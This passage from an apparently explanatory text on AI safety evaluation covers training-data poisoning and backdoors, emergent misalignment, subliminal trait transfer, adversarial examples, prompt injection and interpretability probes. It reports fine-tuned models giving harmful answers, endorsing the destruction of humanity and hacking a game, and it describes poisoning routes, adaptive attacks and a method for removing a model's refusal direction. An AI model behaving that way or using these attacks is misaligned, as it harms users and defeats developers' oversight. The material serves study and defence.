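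One study planted a preference between companies, and the other planted a backdoor. The preference can affect ordinary conversations, so fine-tuning on such conversations may correct it. The backdoor has no effect without its trigger, so training on clean examples should change it little. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations.

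Training a model to take a harmful action also seems to require more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish. With the less effective trigger, the backdoor fired on 20.0 per cent of prompts in a 4-billion-parameter model trained with about 500,000 poisoned documents. It fired on 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues. Each figure comes from a single run, and a run with an intermediate number of poisoned documents gave 0.8 per cent, so the exact values are unreliable.

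Hu and colleagues recommend controls on the agent's actions, because no one can guarantee clean data. Even when the trigger is unknown, software can restrict the agent to approved commands, run it in an isolated environment, or ask a person to confirm risky operations.

### Three measures of damage

Poison can also make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much the perplexity of clean text rises when a share ε of the training tokens is corrupted. Across their training runs, the relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

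Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

The exponent a measures how quickly the damage falls as the share of poison shrinks. Halving the poison halves the damage if a is 1 and quarters it if a is 2. Halder and colleagues prove that a is generally 2 if the loss depends smoothly on ε and clean training has reached a true minimum. A little poison then moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss near a minimum rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

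To explain this, the team solved a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and the learner limits each example's influence. The exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each feature the model has to learn. For one typical setting, it is 0.5 when clean examples are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful, so cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. The exponents differ because plentiful clean examples of a feature outweigh the poisoned ones, while a single poisoned example can dominate a feature when clean examples are scarce.

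This may help explain why a backdoor needs a constant number of documents. If a trigger never occurs in clean text, adding more clean text adds no examples that counteract the poisoned ones. But Halder and colleagues didn't study backdoors, and the link from their regression problem to language models depends on assumptions they haven't proved.

| Study | Effect of the poison | Measure | Main finding |
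|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Rise in perplexity after the trigger | The number of documents matters, not their share |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for one company | Shift in preference before and after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning removes more in larger models |
| Halder and colleagues | General loss of quality | Rise in perplexity on clean text | The exponent varies with model size and training time |

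These results are compatible because they measure different things, and each shows that the share of poison alone doesn't determine the damage. Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, but their results before fine-tuning also fit the idea that a given number of poisoned tokens has about the same effect on models of different sizes. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so 0.01 per cent of the smallest model's data is about 260,000 tokens, and 0.001 per cent of the 709-million-parameter model's data is about 280,000. These amounts shifted the preference by 9.5 points in the smallest model and 11.1 in the larger one. Ten times as much poison shifted it by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

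A developer therefore can't dismiss poisoned documents just because they are a tiny fraction of the training data. But Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents applies to one simple backdoor before any fine-tuning, and it isn't a general threshold for harm.

### Getting text into a training set

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that altering web-scale datasets was practical. Some datasets list web addresses instead of containing the files themselves, so anyone who bought an expired domain could change what later users downloaded. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a cost of about $60 for poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a large set of images with captions. A dataset's publisher can counter this attack by listing a checksum for each file.

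Carlini and colleagues also studied edits to Wikipedia, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the open dataset behind Olmo 3. About 97 per cent come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether comments posted under web pages could reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9 per cent of inserted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the Dolma 3 filters. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data.

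That calculation is probably too favourable to the attacker. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not be enough. The team also inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, so it didn't have to get past the spam protection on live sites. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the false claims.

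Developers can remove comments before training, filter them separately, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously. They can also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as suspicious. Website owners can help by requiring users to log in and limiting how fast they can post.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In poisoning experiments, researchers train in the behaviour they later test for. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning can also cause behaviour that appears nowhere in the data, and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. Fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out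 humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

As a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment then disappeared. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect.

Other teams have since caused emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that people had posted on a chemistry forum, to rule out hidden traits in model-written data. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-rated ones did too, to a lesser extent. Harmful content may therefore not account for the whole effect, because fine-tuning on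 almost anything can partly undo a model's earlier safety training.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the model already contains a harmful persona. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, including villains, and fine-tuning on harmful answers may strengthen the villainous ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that such fine-tuning amplified internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four models. Artificially strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models made their behaviour close to normal.

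*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate to 0.0 per cent, from 27.7 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. Such interventions are good evidence that persona features can cause misaligned answers, but not that they explain every case. Vetter and colleagues traced the features to web stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did.

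A related explanation focuses on the intent implied by the data. Giving someone insecure code suggests malice if they haven't asked for it, but not if it's for a security class. The security-course control supports this explanation but also fits the persona account, since malicious intent could activate the persona.

A third group of explanations concerns training itself. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow data fell. They tried different step-size schedules, but no run fitted the data equally well with clearly less misalignment. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can learn to be broadly harmful more easily and stably than it can learn to be harmful on only one subject. This would be an implicit bias towards solutions that also change the model's answers to unrelated questions.

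*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data could quickly reverse the misalignment. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

### Predicting which answers will change

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect can be predicted before fine-tuning. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the model's activations (the numbers its intermediate layers compute for an input) lay from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for harmfulness.

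The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the fine-tuning data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance gives a perfect ranking. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. Changing the format of the data but not its content, for instance from requests for advice to programming tasks, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

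The −0.73 correlation comes from the layer that worked best for each model, although the correlation held across many layers. On three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues used a different method and found that activations from before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later scores. Distance can therefore help a developer who has the model and the data choose which prompts to test first, but it can't show that a dataset is safe.

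Li and colleagues also argue against the persona account. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, it became harmful, but the harm was unrelated to distance. They also found that the internal direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code was unlike the one in a model trained on medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made that model more misaligned. This is evidence against a single evil persona shared by all such models, but different data could still activate several persona features to different degrees. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from a different mix of models, data and training settings, so we can't use the existing experiments to choose between them.

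### How to measure misalignment

Many studies use the original test, in which a model judges answers to a small set of questions, sometimes fewer than ten. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that applying a different judge or threshold to the same answers substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment. A model that has simply become less capable can also appear misaligned.

They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It excludes questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data, since we would expect a model trained on bad medical advice to give more of it. For 12 of the 13 harmful datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

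The controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the results in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues got a different result with highly rated chemistry answers, perhaps because their training settings or tests were different. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often had very different problems, which can't be seen from a single score. However, the team fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

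General tests can also miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which remedies that developers would naturally try, such as diluting the bad data or fine-tuning on good data afterwards, kept general tests from detecting the misalignment. The models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training data. An assessor therefore needs to know what the fine-tuning data looked like, even if the developer has since trained the model further.

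### Traits hidden in harmless data

A reviewer can recognise insecure code or bad medical advice, but training data can also pass on a trait without any visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out any references to the animal, they trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student acquired the preference.

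Their theory concerns models with the same starting parameters. Suppose the student still has these parameters, while the teacher's differ by a small change δ. For a given input, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. The two outputs then differ by about g·δ, which is each parameter's change times its gradient, added up. If the student learns to match the teacher by gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, its parameters change by

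η(g·δ)g

The component of this step along δ is proportional to (g·δ)², which is never negative. To a first approximation, copying the teacher on any input therefore either moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or leaves it no further away. This holds even if the input is about numbers and the teacher's change was about animals.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting parameters, which suggested that transfer might require the same starting parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer can occur without them, though sharing them makes the effect much stronger. They used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

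| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and looked for unusually strong results, so they could detect an effect that a single comparison would miss. For an assessor, the greatest concern is a student trained on the output of a closely related model, such as another version of itself.

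Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number. In one family of models, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained, and in another, 5 to 36 per cent. A reviewer might therefore notice unusual frequencies by comparing the data with output from an unbiased version of the teacher, but couldn't tell from the frequencies which trait the data would transfer.

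Preferences for animals are harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that number sequences also passed on backdoors and a tendency to cheat. Student models trained only on numbers tried to hack a game in 58.3 per cent of episodes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for only the teacher's trait could miss the related one.

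### What a review of the data can establish

Reading a random sample shows what is common in a dataset but is very unlikely to find any of a few hundred poisoned documents. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a dataset of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million of them. If 250 of those are poisoned, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one. Reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and they would also have to recognise it as poisoned.

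Automatic filters can check every document, but they must catch nearly all the poisoned ones to stop an attack. If a filter removes 90 per cent of them, an attacker who needs 250 in the final dataset can still get them there by supplying 2,500. Hu and colleagues warn that filters have little to detect when the poison is written as ordinary prose.

Fine-tuning datasets are often small enough to read in full. A careful reader can find insecure code, dangerous advice and obvious triggers, but can't reliably predict their effect, because it depends heavily on framing and format. *Knowingly Wrong* cites a proposal to flag suspicious datasets by comparing them with internal persona directions before training. An assessor can check more directly by fine-tuning one copy of the model on the data and another on the same prompts with good answers, using several seeds for each. The assessor can then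 test all the resulting models on general questions and on prompts that resemble the training data.

Records of where the data came from can reveal risks that the text itself doesn't show. They should include which websites supplied the documents, whether strangers could edit them, and which model wrote any synthetic text. If a developer later finds a backdoor in that model, the records show which other models need testing again.

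All this assumes that the developer trained the model on the data under review. If a supplier provides both a dataset and a model, the assessor also needs evidence that the supplier trained the model on that dataset. Even then, a hostile supplier could have planted an undetectable backdoor through the parameters or the random numbers used in training.

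## Experiments that attack finished models

A network that does well on held-out and shifted data can still fail on an adversarial example, an input designed to make it fail. To measure this weakness, researchers attack finished networks by searching for such inputs.

### The gradient with respect to the input

The search usually relies on the same calculation as training, but the attacker changes the input to raise the loss instead of changing the parameters to lower it. In the earlier example with prediction w·x and squared error, the slope of the loss with respect to w was 2 × (prediction − target) × x. The slope with respect to the input x is 2 × (prediction − target) × w. In a large network, backpropagation takes a similar amount of computation for either kind of slope.

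Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of its 10,000 inputs by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and classifies by the sign of the sum. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input with a negative weight by 0.01, each change adds 0.0001 to the sum, for a total of 1. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth as much.

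If an image's score is 0.5, even the largest of a million random changes would probably move it by only about 0.05. A tester who tried only these changes would conclude that the decision is stable, but an attacker can reverse it with a single gradient calculation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, changing each input by ε can move the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same.

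### Discovery and competing explanations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the problem in image classifiers. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that caused an error. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, such changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people but left accuracy at 51 per cent.

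Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on their own network and try it on one they have no access to, though with less success. In one pair of digit-recognition networks, the second misclassified 6.6 per cent of the images altered to fool the first.

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that networks are so non-linear that they contain small pockets of wrong answers, which random sampling hardly ever hits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. They showed that a purely linear classifier has the same weakness. Its error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range. Altering digits with a single gradient step also made a deeper network get 89.4 per cent of them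 wrong.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly. It found that an image and its attacked version usually lie in different linear regions, meaning that different ReLU units are on, and that the network is less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. This refutes the strict version of the explanation. A looser version still holds, because an attacker only needs the slope to predict roughly how the score will change, and the success of one-step attacks shows that it often does.

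Near-linearity explains how tiny changes add up, but not why networks trained on different data share so many weaknesses. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that images contain real patterns that predict the right answer but can be reversed by a tiny change. Networks use these patterns, which people don't notice, because they lower the loss.

To test this, they altered images of one class, such as dogs, until a network classified them as another, such as cats. They labelled the altered images "cat", although the images still looked like dogs, and trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the new network classified about 63 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The small alterations must have contained real information about cats. This also explains why an attack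 designed for one network can work on another, since different networks can learn the same fragile patterns.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. Nakkiran responded in the same year with adversarial examples that fool a network but don't help a new network trained on them classify ordinary images. Gradient descent itself can be another cause, since the theorems on implicit bias show that it can settle on a fragile solution even when the data allow a robust one.

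### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write its objective as

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, and δ for a change to the input x no larger than γ. The inner maximization finds the permitted change that most increases the loss on each training example, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed examples. Finding the true maximum takes too much computation, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in a direction that increases the loss and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. Because PGD can miss the most damaging change,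 a low training loss does not guarantee that the model withstands every permitted change.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training reduced the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on images with random changes of the same size left it at 86.2 per cent. Random changes rarely point in a harmful direction, so the network learns little from them.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category. A permitted change of 8/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to 8.

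| Images and permitted change | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best undefended model on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

A stronger attack could find more errors, so the AutoAttack figures are upper limits on worst-case accuracy. Part of the gap between the defended models and the best undefended model comes from differences in size and training data. Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the defended models' ordinary accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower, depending on the category. About half of these comparisons used a related architecture because no figure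 for the exact one was available. On ImageNet, where all the architectures matched, the average difference was 8.5 points.

Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. After more than ten years of research, its best model for sorting small images into ten classes still misclassifies a quarter of them under attack.

### More data and more computation

Image models trained on more data tend to resist attacks better, but the improvement is slow. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attack success rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in data. Their formula predicts a fall from about 36 to 23 per cent across the whole range of dataset sizes. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the rate was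 13.4 points lower. Models trained on more data also tended to be larger, so these figures don't separate the two effects.

The attacks in that study were coloured masks, image corruptions and changes of style, which are milder than attacks found by searching for the worst case. Six people classified masked images with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every level of difficulty. In the same study, fine-tuning networks on masked images made them more robust to masks with new shapes but not to masks with new colours, so a developer can't assume that training against one attack protects against its variants. For worst-case attacks on CIFAR-10, Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which robustness rose with more data and larger models but levelled off near 90 per cent, partly because some of the altered images also fool people.

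Developers can also give a model more computation when it runs, by letting it reason at length before it answers. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that Zaremba and colleagues reduced the success of many text attacks on a reasoning model this way. But the success rate of image attacks fell only from 46 to 39 per cent.

McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still recognize what is in the altered image. They used 200 photographs, each with 30 possible answers, to test three related models that take both images and text as input.

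| Adversarial training | Ordinary images, without and with reasoning | Attacked images, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |

Reasoning produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy on attacked images only for the two models with adversarial training. It raised their accuracy on ordinary images by about as much, so it seems to have made them better at the task in general. For the undefended model, the gap in accuracy between ordinary and attacked images grew from 31.5 to 37.5 points. Extra computation is therefore useful alongside adversarial training but is a poor substitute for it.

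### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Many published defences seemed strong because their developers had tested them only with standard attacks. Some defences round the input, add randomness or flatten the loss, which makes the gradient zero or misleading. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, even though small changes to the input can still cause errors. An attacker who knows about the defence can estimate a more useful gradient or search without one. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on zero or misleading gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences.

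*PRBench*, a recent paper, includes results for a network trained on the most damaging of many random changes to each image. The network was 42 per cent accurate under PGD with 10 steps, 33 per cent with 20 steps, and 0 per cent under AutoAttack. The 10-step test alone would have suggested substantial robustness. The fall from 42 to 33 per cent was a warning, because it showed that 10 steps were too few for the attack to finish.

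In response to such failures, researchers adopted stricter rules for evaluating defences:

- State what the attacker can change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system.
- Assume that the attacker knows the defence, and design an attack specifically against it.
- Use several attacks, at least one of them without gradients, and count an input as robust only if all of them fail.
- Check that success rises with more steps and larger changes. If a very large permitted change doesn't bring accuracy close to zero, the attack is probably faulty.

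AutoAttack covers much of the third rule, but a fixed set of attacks can't satisfy the second rule. If a new defence comes with only an AutoAttack score, an assessor should ask who tried to break it, how long they had, and whether they knew how it worked.

### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

A network has worst-case robustness on an input if no permitted change to that input causes an error. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the answer stays correct when the change is random. Zhang and colleagues measured both for the same image classifier under different training methods. The noise columns in the table below show the approximate share of all images that the network gets right with noise, calculated by multiplying its accuracy on ordinary images by the share of correct answers that survive the noise.

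| Training | Ordinary images | Random noise up to 0.03 | Random noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | About 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness without extra effort, and that separate methods for it may hardly be needed. That is true of the share of correct answers that stay correct under noise, but it leaves out that adversarial training makes the network get more ordinary images wrong. For a factory with a fixed camera and only slight sensor noise, a network trained with random noise gets about ten more images in a hundred right than an adversarially trained one. With strong noise, the adversarially trained network is better, though it takes about ten times as long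 to train as an ordinary network.

The choice between measuring worst-case robustness and measuring a failure rate under realistic noise depends mainly on whether anyone gains from an error and can influence the input. Spam filters, malware detectors and content moderation need worst-case robustness, because people who want to get past them can keep trying. For a machine that sorts fruit, a failure rate is more informative, provided that the test noise resembles the real noise. The rate must still be low enough for the number of items handled. At one error in 100,000, a system that handles a million items a day makes ten errors a day.

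### False readings in a model of a heat exchanger

A system that normally faces only natural noise needs worst-case testing if an intruder could alter its sensor data. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that replace slow physical simulations of a type of heat exchanger considered for advanced nuclear reactors. Each network predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points from 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and 100 values for heat flow along the wall. All four architectures had an average error of only 1.3 to 1.5 per cent on 310 test cases.

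The simulated attacker could change a few inputs, but only to values within one standard deviation of the training average, so each value looked normal by itself. The attack used no gradients. It started with many random candidates, combined and varied them, and kept those that changed the prediction most. An attack counted as successful if the prediction moved by more than 30 per cent.

| Architecture | One input changed | Three inputs changed | Ten inputs changed |
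|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |

Random testing would have missed most of these vulnerabilities. With three inputs changed on S-DeepONet, the directed search succeeded in 94.5 per cent of cases, while 50 random attempts per case succeeded in only 1.0 per cent. On POD-DeepONet, PGD succeeded in at most 6 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the gradient-free search, so testing with PGD alone would have made that network look much safer than it was.

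Roy and colleagues emphasise that every successful attack on a single input passed a standard check for unusual outputs, but fewer than a quarter of single-input attacks succeeded. Attacks that changed three or more inputs were the most effective, but they were also much easier to notice, since at most 28 per cent of the successful ones passed the check.

The measure of success also has a weakness, because it compares the new prediction with the network's own earlier one, not with a simulation of the altered inputs. If the fluid really came in faster, the flow should change, so part of the shift may be correct. Accurate models should respond alike, but single-input changes that worked on one architecture mostly failed on the others, which suggests that much of the shift is the network's own error. This evidence is limited, though, because even a shift of 29 per cent counts as a failure.

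The study covers one benchmark and assumes that the attacker already controls the sensor data. It doesn't show that anyone could attack a working reactor this way. For similar systems, Roy and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions of networks with different architectures and checking whether the inputs are consistent with physical laws such as conservation of energy.

### Prompt injection

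In prompt injection, a language model carries out an instruction that an attacker has hidden in its input, such as an email that a user asks it to summarise. The attack doesn't depend on tiny numerical changes.

This is possible because software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside text into one sequence of tokens, and the same attention calculation processes all of them. Special markers can show where each part begins, and developers train models to give outside text less authority. But this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the architecture prevents text in an email from influencing the model's next action.

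Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into forms that expected a name or an address. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be solved as completely, because current language models don't enforce a boundary between commands and data.

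Developers therefore report success rates. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan that used only strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6 per cent of cases, and at least one of a hundred in 63.0 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the figure after a hundred would be about 99 per cent, so the model must resist attacks much better in some situations than in others. Newer models may do better, but a low success rate for single attempts does not mean that an attacker who can send a hundred emails is unlikely to succeed.

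In a 2025 competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 of those attempts led to a forbidden action. That is about 3 per cent, but the rate depends on the participants' skill and on the tasks, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures.

Adaptive attacks have broken defences that had appeared to work, as they did in image classification. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90 per cent against most of them.

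Telling the model to ignore embedded instructions isn't a reliable defense either. McDonald and colleagues placed hostile text in a photograph, told their models to disregard any text in the image, and used a gradient-based attack to alter the pixels. The instruction made the model with extensive adversarial training much harder to attack, but it made the undefended model easier to attack.

Since no current defence stops every injection, an assessor also needs to find out what the model could do after a successful one. If an assistant can read email but can't send messages or open links, an attacker may be able to falsify a summary but can't make the assistant forward the inbox.

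## Inspecting a network's internals

A record of every number a network computes doesn't explain its output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers mean.

### Secrecy, size and the lack of a short description

People call a network opaque for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. One reason is that the developer keeps the parameters secret. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, don't publish the parameters of the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, so outsiders can't inspect them. Publishing the parameters, or giving an assessor confidential access, would solve that problem.

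Another is size. Anyone can download K2-Horizon, but reading the largest model's 379 billion parameters at one per second would take about 12,000 years. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) call this opacity in practice and add that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it. Better tools can help, as they do with any large body of data.

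Some behaviour may also have no short description. Suppose a function takes twenty on-off inputs and gives an unrelated yes or no for each of the roughly one million combinations. Any complete description of it needs about a million entries. A language model that has memorised millions of separate facts is partly like this, and no tool could explain it both fully and briefly.

Some learned behaviour has a short description. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned addition that wraps around at 113. They found that it represented each number as an angle and added the angles. When they removed the parts of the computation that this explanation didn't need, the network still worked. Wood and Rebera's conclusion that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice may therefore be too strong. Nobody knows how much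 of a large language model's behaviour could be explained as compactly.

### Why one unit rarely has one meaning

Researchers can start with a single unit, or neuron, by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Often these inputs cover several unrelated subjects. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in small networks in 2022.

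Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The network can place the features at 120 degrees to one another:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the neurons' values with that feature's direction, multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well when features seldom occur together, as is true of most subjects in text. But the first neuron's value changes for all three features, so studying that neuron alone would reveal no single meaning.

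A layer with more neurons has room for many more features. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 3 per cent, so a layer of 1,000 neurons can hold far more than 1,000 features with little interference.

### Probes

If a network represents a feature as a direction in its activations, a researcher with labelled examples of the feature can easily find that direction by training a probe, which is a small classifier, on the activations. The simplest probe takes the average activations for examples with the feature, subtracts the average for examples without it, and scores each new input by the dot product of its activations with the difference.

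Anthropic tested such probes in 2024 on models it had deliberately trained to have backdoors. The researchers made the probe from a few question-and-answer pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no, and used no examples of the trigger. A randomly chosen prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers warned, however, that backdoors that arise in other ways might be harder to detect.

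A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and watch the output. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 for refusals in 13 open chat models. Removing one direction from the activations made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, so the direction does affect refusals. An attacker with the parameters can use the same method to remove a model's refusals without any training.

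### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without labels. An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts a layer's activations x into a long list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …)

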